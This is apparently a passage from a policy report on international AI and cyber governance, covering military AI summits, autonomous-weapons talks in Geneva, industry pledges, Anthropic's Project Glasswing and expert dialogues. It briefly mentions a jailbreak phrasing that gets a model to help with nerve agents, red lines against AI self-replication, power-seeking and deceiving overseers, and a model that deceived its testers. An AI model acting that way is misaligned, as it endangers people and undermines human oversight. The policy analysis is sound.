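The US government's absence also affects American companies' promises. Signers commit to meet safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important of these authorities is the US government, which has not promised to set any standards.

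But the clubs share some members, which partly makes up for the missing US signature. The Paris text gives the network of AI institutes a role in making test results comparable, and the United States belongs to that network, so American testers could contribute to the common framework without their government endorsing it. The Chinese association has no similar way to contribute.

France found agreement easier to reach on protecting children from AI. Dozens of countries signed a separate declaration on the subject, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Few governments think that keeping untested chatbots away from children will make them lose a technology race. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. The OECD's AI principles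 reached the G20 by a similar route. Downs and colleagues recommended this sequence, in which the club writes first and the wider body joins later. However, the OECD principles were much less demanding than requirements for outside testing and shutdown mechanisms.

### Military AI: fewer signatures each time

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military uses of AI, called REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). The organisers invited the United States and China but not Russia.

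| Summit | Text | Countries endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | A short call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | A "blueprint for action" | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 20 principles | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

As the texts became more detailed, the rivals dropped out one after the other. This fits the trade-off between breadth and depth, but the drop in 2026 also has another explanation. Reuters reported from A Coruña that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitate to sign. The US government had also changed since it endorsed the Seoul blueprint under Biden, and Trump's officials disliked international AI texts in general. With three summits and several things changing at once, nobody can say how much the extra detail mattered.

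The Seoul blueprint included a passage on keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse the blueprint in September 2024 but agreed to a similar sentence with Biden in Lima two months later. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or it may prefer to make such statements as one of two equals rather than as one of 61 signers of a text that American allies drafted. In that case, a forum could include a rival and propose wording it accepts, yet still fail to get its endorsement.

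Military AI is also a difficult subject for any group. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can yet determine what an AI system will do in battle. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ only in their software, which an operator can change after the inspectors leave. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that it may be too early for limits and suggest confidence-building measures in the meantime.

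### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The widest forum on military AI is a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. The group deals with autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The convention's members have discussed them for more than a decade.

By the autumn of 2026, most governments wanted to start writing rules on AI weapons. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower plan of 15 days of talks in each of two years.

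The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then shrank. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the successive wordings are informative whether or not one supports that aim.

| When | What the experts would do |
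|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term few delegates understood |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
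| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russian delegates reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). A coalition of campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, but their number made no difference because decisions required consensus.

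The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft a text. The members dropped a commitment to include prohibitions in it. After the drafting, they will decide, again by consensus, whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, so Russia or the United States can still refuse. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, acknowledged that the glass might be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

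The reasons for optimism are that the great powers have to keep explaining their positions to each other and to everyone else, and that a draft will be ready if their governments change their minds. But delay may make agreement harder. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike on their own are already in limited use. By the end of 2028, several armed forces may have built their plans around such weapons and be less willing to give them up.

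Løvold says states that are serious about rules will have to look elsewhere. Some did so after this same convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996. Canada led willing governments in negotiating outside it, and they completed a full ban the next year. About 160 states have joined the ban, and they have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined but has hardly used such mines since 1991.

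Russia never joined the mine ban either, and it has laid mines across much of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced they were leaving the ban because they did not want to give up a weapon their neighbour was using. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would demand the most from these same countries.

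## Companies and independent experts at the table

Governments can promise not to attack each other's power grids, but they write little of the software involved and run few of the networks. They may also be among the last to notice an attack. In December 2020, the American security company FireEye was investigating a break-in at its own network when it found that hackers had hidden a back door in an update to a network management program made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the hackers had used it to enter at least nine US government agencies. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

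With AI, governments depend on companies even more. Until a developer releases a new model or shows it to officials, nobody outside the company may know what it can do. War on the Rocks describes the biggest technology companies' power over cyberspace as "quasi-sovereign" and lists diplomacy among their current activities.

### Four roles for a company

A company may come to a forum as a source of facts, a party to a pledge, an operator of defences or a lobbyist. Most companies fill several of these roles at once, and other participants cannot easily tell which role a company is speaking in.

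Engineers in rival countries can share technical facts fairly easily. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs inside millions of systems, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The foundation wrote a fix that protected anyone who installed it, in either country. China's industry ministry then suspended Alibaba's cloud division from an information-sharing partnership for six months because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. A Chinese rule that took effect in September 2021 requires companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft suspects that Chinese state hackers benefit from these reports.

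Companies can affect a war directly. A few hours before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Microsoft spotted destructive software aimed at Ukrainian networks, and within three hours it updated its antivirus program to detect it. Later that year Elon Musk refused to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet, saying he did not want to be complicit in a major escalation. No government made that decision, whether or not Musk judged the danger correctly.

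A company that joins a pledge can promise only what it controls. It can promise not to sell a hacking tool or release a model, but it cannot promise that its government will stay out of a rival country's networks.

Microsoft says industry should have "a voice, not a vote" when states decide on cyber rules. This is a reasonable principle, but Microsoft has a commercial interest in what forums discuss. It makes much of the software that hackers attack and also sells products to defend it, so it gains if a forum focuses more on the conduct of states than on the quality of software.

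### The Cybersecurity Tech Accord

In 2017, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" under which states would promise not to attack companies or critical infrastructure. States did not adopt it. In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 other companies announced their own agreement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect all customers regardless of the motive for an attack, to refuse to help governments launch cyberattacks, to help users defend themselves, and to work together (PR Newswire, 2018). Facebook signed, but the World Economic Forum's *These large tech companies vow not to aid government cyber attacks* (2018) lists Google, Amazon and Apple among the prominent companies that did not.

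In the accord's promise about governments, the companies refuse only to help with attacks on "innocent citizens and enterprises". Robert Gorwa and Anton Peez, in a chapter of *Governing Cyberspace* (Broeders and van den Berg, 2020), point out that this leaves a company free to help one state attack another. The promise also does not cover lawful demands for data, which an intelligence service can often use to get what it would otherwise have to steal.

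Gorwa and Peez think Microsoft's history helps to explain the accord. In 2007 the company became the first partner in PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency obtained foreigners' data. When Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, Microsoft risked losing the trust of customers around the world. By promising to protect everyone, and getting competitors to promise the same, it could repair its reputation without putting itself at a disadvantage. Smaller companies simply wanted to be associated with larger ones. By July 2019 the accord had 110 members, 40 of which had issued public statements about joining, and several of these statements advertised the company's place beside Microsoft and Facebook.

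A promise made from mixed motives can still be worth something, because a company that fears for its reputation has a reason to keep it. But this depends on customers finding out if the company breaks the promise, and the accord has no public procedure for checking. Gorwa and Peez contrast the accord with the Global Network Initiative, an older agreement on privacy and free expression, whose member companies undergo an independent assessment every two years.

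The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report*, published in 2026, describes what members did under each promise, but it does not examine whether any member has helped a government attack anyone. Under the promise about attacks, it lists contributions to talks on commercial spyware. The report puts membership at 150 companies, while an earlier accord announcement put it at 162. Of the 150, 60% are North American and 5%, or about eight companies, are from the Asia-Pacific region. A promise kept by these companies might make some American operations harder, but it would have little effect on Chinese ones.

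### The Paris Call of 2018

In November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which his government had prepared with Microsoft's help. Governments, companies and civil society groups could endorse its nine voluntary principles. Signers agree to protect people and critical infrastructure, the core systems of the internet, elections, and trade secrets. They also agree to limit the spread of malicious tools, make products secure throughout their life, and encourage basic security habits. The last two principles oppose private companies hacking back at their attackers and support international norms.

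The early figures come from Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues' *Cyberspace and Geopolitics* (2020), and the later ones from the Paris Call's *Advancing International Cyber Norms* (2021).

| | States | Companies | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | More than 67 | 358 | 139 |
| January 2020 | 76 | 631 | 343 |
| Late 2021 | About 80 | More than 700 | Almost 400 |

The United States, China, Russia and India did not join the Paris Call at first. Some of the experts consulted by Ruhl and colleagues thought that the United States might have joined if France had given it a say in the wording. Russia and China may have objected to the Call's support for the Budapest Convention, a European treaty on cybercrime that neither has joined. The United States and the European Union joined in November 2021 (Hendrix, 2021, *US and EU join Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*).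 Writing for the US State Department, Price (2021), in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security*, presented the US decision as part of a renewed commitment to international cooperation. The United States had changed presidents by then, but the Call's text was the same.

Companies from the absent countries could sign without their governments. Huawei joined in 2019, and the Washington Examiner's *Answering the Paris Call* mentions Kaspersky, a Moscow-based security company. In principle this gives a forum some contact with a rival's industry. But some experts whom Ruhl and colleagues consulted doubted that Huawei was sincere, and the organisers required only a willingness to sign. Huawei's engineers might well follow the principles on secure products, but the company could hardly refuse a demand from Chinese intelligence by citing the Paris Call.

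In May 2021, Microsoft and the accounting firm KPMG sent more than 1,000 signers a survey on protecting critical infrastructure, to find out what they were doing. The counts in the published charts add up to only about 19 replies. Nearly a third of respondents had no plan for handling a major incident or did not know whether they had one, and more than 40% did not assess the security of their suppliers. The most committed signers were probably the most likely to reply, so the figures for the whole group may have been worse. The survey also could not show whether signing had changed anything, because nobody had asked the same organisations before they signed.

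Ruhl and colleagues observe that states hide their cyber operations, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a norm reflects what states actually do. They found that states appear to show some restraint about tampering with financial data, but much less about critical infrastructure.

Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, which tries to curb the trade in commercial hacking tools, and in April 2025 they launched a code of practice for governments. A Ukrainian study, as relayed by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, found little sign that the signers had changed their behaviour. Spyware companies or their equipment were still present in seven signing countries, including France. This is an early and rough measure, because the code was then about a year old at most and a spyware company may be operating lawfully. It still suggests that governments can endorse a pledge on hacking tools without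 doing much about the companies in their own countries.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work together on the safety of the most capable AI models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its members fund research, compare safety practices and publish advice. In March 2025 they announced an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and dangerous abilities they discover.

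Suppose one member company learns that phrasing requests in a particular way gets its model to help with a nerve agent. Competitors' models may have the same weakness, and a warning lets them fix it before criminals try the same phrasing on them. The company gives up very little by sharing, because a disaster caused by any leading model would hurt the whole industry. This parallel exchange among companies does not require any member to hold back a model because another does.

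All six of these members are American, so a Chinese developer whose model had the same weakness might not be told about it. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share signs that Chinese companies were training models on answers from the three companies' models. They have a commercial right to protect their work, and a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the Forum is a safety body, and when it helps American companies keep Chinese ones from catching up, Beijing can reasonably see it as part of the rivalry.

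### Who gets to use Mythos

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares its flaw-finding model Claude Mythos with selected organisations, combines the two purposes even more closely. It began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. It chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

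The partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected other companies to have models of similar ability within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, so the project had limited time to repair software before attackers could use such models. No Chinese organisation took part. A Financial Times source quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* said the added organisations came from countries friendly to the United States, such as Australia, Japan, India and Germany.

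The project can make both rivals safer and still alarm one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American and Chinese networks each contain 100 serious flaws, 60 of them in software that both countries use. The partners repair most of the flaws in the shared software and in software used only in America.

| Serious flaws | American networks | Chinese networks |
|---|---|---|
| In shared software | 60, falling to 10 | 60, falling to 10 |
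| In software used only at home | 40, falling to 10 | 40, unchanged |
| Total | 100, falling to 20 | 100, falling to 50 |

A Chinese hospital that mainly fears criminals should welcome this, because half of its flaws are gone. But a Chinese general will notice that China, which started with as many flaws as America, now has two and a half times as many. He may ask for more hackers to make up the difference.

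Even the hospital benefits only if it installs the repair promptly. Once a repair is published, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, then attack anyone who has not yet updated. The partners know about a flaw before the repair comes out and can prepare, while outsiders can start only when it is published, at the same time as the attackers.

Unrepaired flaws give Beijing another reason for suspicion. Anthropic says that models now find flaws faster than people can check, report and repair them. While the backlog lasts, a list of the unrepaired flaws would be extremely useful to an intelligence service. There is no public evidence that American intelligence has used the project's findings in this way, but Beijing cannot check.

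Anthropic had good reasons to leave out Chinese organisations. Attackers could use the model as well as defenders could, and a Chinese software company that found flaws in its own products would have to report them to its government within 48 hours. But Anthropic could help Chinese users without giving them the model. If its partners find a flaw in a Chinese company's program, they can send the company the details and give it time to write a fix, as the Alibaba engineer did for the Americans. Security researchers have long treated each other's products this way. The Chinese government might still learn of the flaw before the public does, which is a real risk, but a smaller one than letting Chinese hackers use Mythos to search for new flaws.

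Events in June showed how much control the company had over access to its models. Anthropic had discussed the expansion with the US government before announcing it on 2 June. On 9 June, by Brookings' account, it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks sensitive requests about hacking and biology. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and in response the company withdrew Fable 5 from the public altogether. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but not on Mythos.

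In April a company decided who could use a dangerous tool, and by mid-June its government was deciding. The government could do so only because it knew about the model. A foreign water company that relies on American AI for its defence has to allow for the chance that Washington will cut it off, even if Anthropic would rather continue. Similarly, if American developers promised a forum that they would share defensive tools with China, Beijing would want the US government to confirm the promise. American developers would have the same doubt about a Chinese company's promise, since Beijing punished Alibaba for warning foreigners before telling the government.

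### The lawsuit over slowing down

Companies also face legal limits when they make promises to each other. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together and put more effort into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly responded favourably the same day. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that six days later four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued all four in a federal court in California, alleging antitrust violations.

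The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They argue that the leaders' statements amount to an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers therefore get less for their money. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, says it is dangerous to leave AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" among powerful companies.

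Amodei had foreseen the problem and, in his essay, asked the government to help with such discussions or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not need an exemption or a law to start work. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to something. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, competitors who act alike have not necessarily conspired, and four executives who praised an idea on the same day may only have acted alike. If the court finds an agreement, good intentions may not be much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The judges thought Congress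 should decide whether competition was too dangerous.

Under American antitrust law, companies face much less risk when they share facts than when they make reciprocal commitments. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies that properly exchange technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break the law. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about weaknesses in models are fairly similar to those exchanges. The greatest legal risk comes from a reciprocal commitment, such as a promise by each company to train its next model more slowly if the others do the same. But slowing a race may require such a promise, because a company that slows down alone expects to lose customers to the others.

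Rowley's objection deserves an answer apart from the law, because companies that set the pace of AI together could use safety as an excuse to compete less or to keep out newcomers. Government supervision of their discussions would partly address this, since officials could see what the companies agreed to and the public could hold the officials responsible. It would not solve the international problem. No Chinese developer took part in the exchange of 12 September, and an agreement among four American companies would leave Alibaba and DeepSeek free to catch up.

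### Pugwash and the limits on missile defence

Independent experts have no products to sell and can meet a rival's experts when companies and officials cannot. The best-known example of such meetings is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. Two years earlier, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein had called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons.

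Pugwash participants helped spread the surprising idea that defences against nuclear missiles could make both sides less safe. Suppose a state believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on its rival to deter an attack. If the rival builds a defence that stops half of incoming warheads, the state will want 200, and will probably build even more in case the defence works better than expected. The rival then faces a larger arsenal, despite having spent heavily on its defence.

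The American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash meeting in India in early 1964. Their Soviet colleagues disagreed, because defending one's own people seemed obviously right. The discussion continued at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, whose American side was led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. The Soviet participants belonged to the Academy of Sciences, and some advised the government or had friends who did, so they could take the argument to officials at home.

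It took a long time to have any visible effect. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected it. A year later the Soviet government agreed to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

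*Unarmed Forces* (1999), by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, draws on Soviet documents and interviews with people who took part, and concludes that the scientists' contacts mattered. The evidence for a route of influence is good, because the same argument appears first in the meetings, then among Soviet scientists, and later in Soviet policy. It is harder to show that the policy would have been different without the meetings, because there were other reasons for it. The missile defence around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and the US Senate narrowly approved an American system in 1969, which gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. Soviet support for the American proposal also came from outside Pugwash. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had designed nuclear weapons and could do the calculations himself, wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of it in July 1967.

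The meetings most likely helped Soviet officials understand the American argument sooner and take it more seriously. If the Americans had offered it only at a summit, it would have looked like a trick to stop the Soviet Union from defending itself. By the time the governments negotiated, each had people who had been discussing the subject with the other side for years.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

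Leading AI scientists have tried something similar since October 2023, when they held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in England. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The organisers include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada and Andrew Yao from Tsinghua University in Beijing, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

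In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, try to increase its own power improperly, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. These red lines also covered carrying out serious cyberattacks without human control and deceiving the people responsible for the system. In Venice that September, the participants proposed that national authorities work together on AI emergencies, including by reporting incidents to each other.

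Officials later adopted some similar ideas. In May 2024, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to identify intolerable levels of risk and to hold back any model they could not keep below those levels. One was the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

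Neither sequence is strong evidence that the dialogues caused what followed. Anthropic had published a policy based on danger thresholds in September 2023, before the scientists' first meeting, and British officials had been working with companies on safety promises for some time. Cold War hotlines were an even earlier model for incident channels. Stronger evidence of the scientists' influence would be an official's account of reading their proposal, or a draft that borrowed their wording.

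The evidence that some participants had access to leaders is better. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in June 2024 to praise his work, and the following month a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety. The letter shows that Beijing respected Yao, but it is not known whether his advice influenced the committee's decision. Many other Chinese experts were advising on the same subject.

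### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution in Washington and a security research centre at Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks on military AI since October 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the talks at first. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how humans should stay in control. They also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, whereas governments at the UN could not agree to attempt one for cyber terms.

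The experts also discussed the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima in November 2024. This is the closest match between an unofficial AI discussion and an official statement. People in the dialogue had unusually good access to officials. Fu had spent her career in the foreign ministry, and Colin Kahl, an American participant, had run policy at the Pentagon until 2023.

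But the United States had adopted a similar rule in 2022, so the experts cannot have given Washington the idea. American officials had also publicly urged China to make such a promise in May 2024. The dialogue could have helped Washington judge whether Beijing would agree, and in what words. Chinese experts could discuss possible wording without committing their government, and American experts could report their reactions. This is plausible, but no public record of the negotiations shows that it happened. Most people who describe the dialogue as influential have taken part in it.

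### Speaking for the state, or for nobody

Critics say experts from an authoritarian country are not independent. Soviet scientists needed official permission to attend Pugwash, and a professor at Tsinghua can suffer if a remark abroad displeases the party. Such experts may present the government's position as their own opinion, which could mislead Americans about how much disagreement there is in Beijing.

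This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn what Chinese scientists privately think. It matters less for reaching the Chinese government, because a participant with no official connections would have nobody to report to. Fu Ying was useful to the Brookings talks partly because her former colleagues would listen to her. The Americans only needed to remember that she might be telling them what those colleagues wanted them to hear. American participants also have ties. Former officials may hope to return to government, and many AI scientists have worked for the companies whose products they discuss.

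The opposite complaint is that the experts have no influence. Scientists who already agree can meet and sign a statement while their governments continue to race. This has probably been the result of many unofficial meetings, but nobody keeps a list of them. Pugwash held dozens of conferences, and people usually cite the same few successes. An estimate of what a typical dialogue achieves would have to include all the others. Dialogues cost little, however, and the missile defence case suggests that a government deciding after two years whether to continue one may be judging too early.

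Experts may also give away knowledge that helps a rival. An American scientist who explains how a model deceived its testers may have to describe how the company trained it. Officials have security rules and colleagues who watch for mistakes, but a professor at an informal dinner may not realise which details would help a rival.

The danger of revealing technical secrets is smaller when participants stick to published research, as many academic AI scientists can. Discussing red lines or what counts as an incident requires few such secrets. The danger is greater for employees of leading companies, who know unpublished methods and may want to impress their counterparts. A sensible organiser would have each side clear its technical papers before the meeting, and leave discussion of testing unreleased models to officials and staff whom their governments have authorised for it.

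## What keeps a forum alive, and when to leave it

Professors and retired generals can often keep meeting when relations between their countries turn bad, but governments may call off meetings between officials. Between 2014 and 2024, China stopped talks with the United States on cyber conduct, military safety and nuclear arms, each time in protest at US actions outside the talks. The United States twice stopped talks with Russia for the same kind of reason.

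Linkage means making one set of talks depend on conduct in another dispute, as when a government refuses to discuss accidents at sea because the other side has sold weapons to a neighbour. Insulation is the opposite, where two governments keep a set of talks going regardless of what they do to each other elsewhere.

### A cheap way to protest

Cancelling a meeting is an easy way for a government to protest. No exporter loses a sale, the protest takes effect the same day, and the government can reverse it later without passing a law. Cancelling may also prevent a worse response, because a leader who has to be seen responding to an insult can call off a working group instead of imposing sanctions or sending ships.

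The drawback of breaking off talks is that governments usually do it in tense years, when the talks prevent the most escalation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two navies have a dangerous incident in 10% of calm years and 40% of tense ones, and that regular talks would keep one incident in four from escalating. Going without the talks would then add 2.5 percentage points to the risk of escalation in a calm year and 10 in a tense one.

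Linkage also works as a punishment only if the other side values the talks more than the side that cancels them does. China has long suspected that safety arrangements at sea make American patrols near its coast easier, so it gives up little by cancelling talks about them. For the same reason, Washington learns little from the cancellation about how far China would go over the dispute that caused it.

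### Five breaks and what followed

| Trigger | What stopped | Length of the break | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's seizure of Crimea, March 2014 | The US suspended a cyber working group with Russia | About two years | The emergency cyber links stayed open |
| US charges against five Chinese officers, May 2014 | China suspended a cyber working group | The group never met again; a replacement opened after about 18 months | Chinese hacking fell during the break |
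| Russia's invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | The US ended talks on ransomware | At least three years | Joint work against criminal hackers stopped |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | China cancelled three series of military talks | 17 to 25 months | China refused some calls; no fatal accident |
| US arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | China halted arms control talks | No second round appears to have followed | The leaders still made a joint nuclear statement |

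The 2022 break between China and the United States is the most worrying, because it cut contact between armed forces operating close together. On 5 August, the day after Chinese forces fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation in five other fields, including climate and drug control. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore the military talks. Defence policy officials met again in January 2024, the maritime group met in April, and the commanders spoke in September.

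In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The count began in the autumn of 2021, well before Pelosi's visit, so it does not show that the break in talks caused the increase. American officials reported fewer intercepts after the leaders' agreement. The restored talks may have helped, or Xi may have decided to calm relations and ordered both the return to talks and the reduction in intercepts.

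The 2014 break with China gives some reason to doubt that talks are essential. FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions started to fall in the middle of that year, just after Beijing suspended the working group, so the group did not cause the fall.

The ransomware talks that Biden and Vladimir Putin started in June 2021 had produced arrests by January 2022, when Russia's security service detained several members of REvil, a gang that had attacked American companies. Washington ended the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russian courts later convicted some of the men, mainly over stolen payment data and not over the attacks in the United States. Washington may not have lost much by ending the talks, because Moscow had tolerated such gangs for years and made the arrests while it was massing troops and had reason to look cooperative.

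The other government did not reverse the act that caused offence in any of the five cases. The United States kept its charges against the Chinese officers and continued selling arms to Taiwan, and another group of American legislators landed in Taipei nine days after China's August 2022 announcement. The protests may have discouraged later acts. In April 2023, the next House speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei. But the missiles China fired in August 2022 are a more likely reason for that choice than the cancelled meetings.

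Each of China's three suspensions was also followed within six months by a meeting between the two presidents, in Beijing in 2014, Bali in 2022 and Lima in 2024. China cancelled specialist meetings, which few people would miss, and kept the ones that gave its leader prestige. A dialogue between AI testers would be in the first group.

### When a technical body expels a rival

FIRST, the association of incident response teams, exists so that people who defend computer networks can warn each other quickly. It has twice suspended members because of conflicts between states.

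In May 2019 the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on its export blacklist. FIRST, which is incorporated in the United States, suspended Huawei that September because it could not be sure that sharing technical information with the company was legal. Customers in many countries were using Huawei equipment, and anyone who found a flaw in it lost one of the usual ways to discuss a fix with the company, though they could still write to it directly.

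In March 2022, a month after the invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its Russian and Belarusian teams. The security argument was better this time, because if Ukrainian defenders told other members how they had detected a piece of Russian malware, a Russian member could tell its government, and the attackers would know they needed a new version. But the suspension applied to every Russian team, including any that only protected banks from thieves.

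American engineers had a related problem in the bodies that write technical standards. After the United States blacklisted Huawei, company lawyers could not say whether explaining a design in a meeting that Huawei attended counted as exporting it. Some engineers stopped speaking in meetings, while Huawei's engineers kept making proposals. The engineering society IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within a week. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let companies share certain technology with Huawei for standards development without a licence. It extended the rule to other blacklisted companies in 2022.

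This is probably the clearest example of insulation written into law. The engineers could talk even though Huawei stayed on the blacklist. But the exemption came 13 months late and covered standards, which are only a small part of what FIRST's members discuss. A government that wants such contacts to survive its next round of sanctions could include an exemption from the start.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

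On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them part of the UN. Most deal with subjects such as climate, development and migration, but three are directly relevant to cyber or AI policy.

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, based in The Hague, matches countries that need cybersecurity training with governments and companies that can provide it. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that defend human rights on the internet, has a task force on AI. The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, in Helsinki, helps EU and NATO countries prepare for sabotage, disinformation and cyberattacks.

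Neither China nor Russia belongs to any of the three, so the United States lost no contact with its rivals by leaving. It more likely lost influence over third countries. An African government that can no longer get American help through the Hague forum may turn to a Chinese programme. The withdrawal order did not cover the UN cyber talks or the UN's telecommunications agency, where the United States meets China and Russia.

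### The chip rule before Shenzhen

China had several occasions to break off talks in the autumn of 2026. In October Washington told its civilian agencies to stop using AI products from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry expressed "resolute opposition", as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports. In November the United States signed an AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries. Asked on 16 November whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive circles but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service.

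The new chip rule came out the same day, as Trump left for Asia. It requires licences for chips bound for five countries and also targets Chinese companies that rent American computing power abroad. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that the rule took effect immediately and requires overseas data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries to identify who is using their machines. Systems that online retailers and social media companies use are exempt.

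China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted but also asked it to resume consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days later, Xi met Trump in Shenzhen as planned. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

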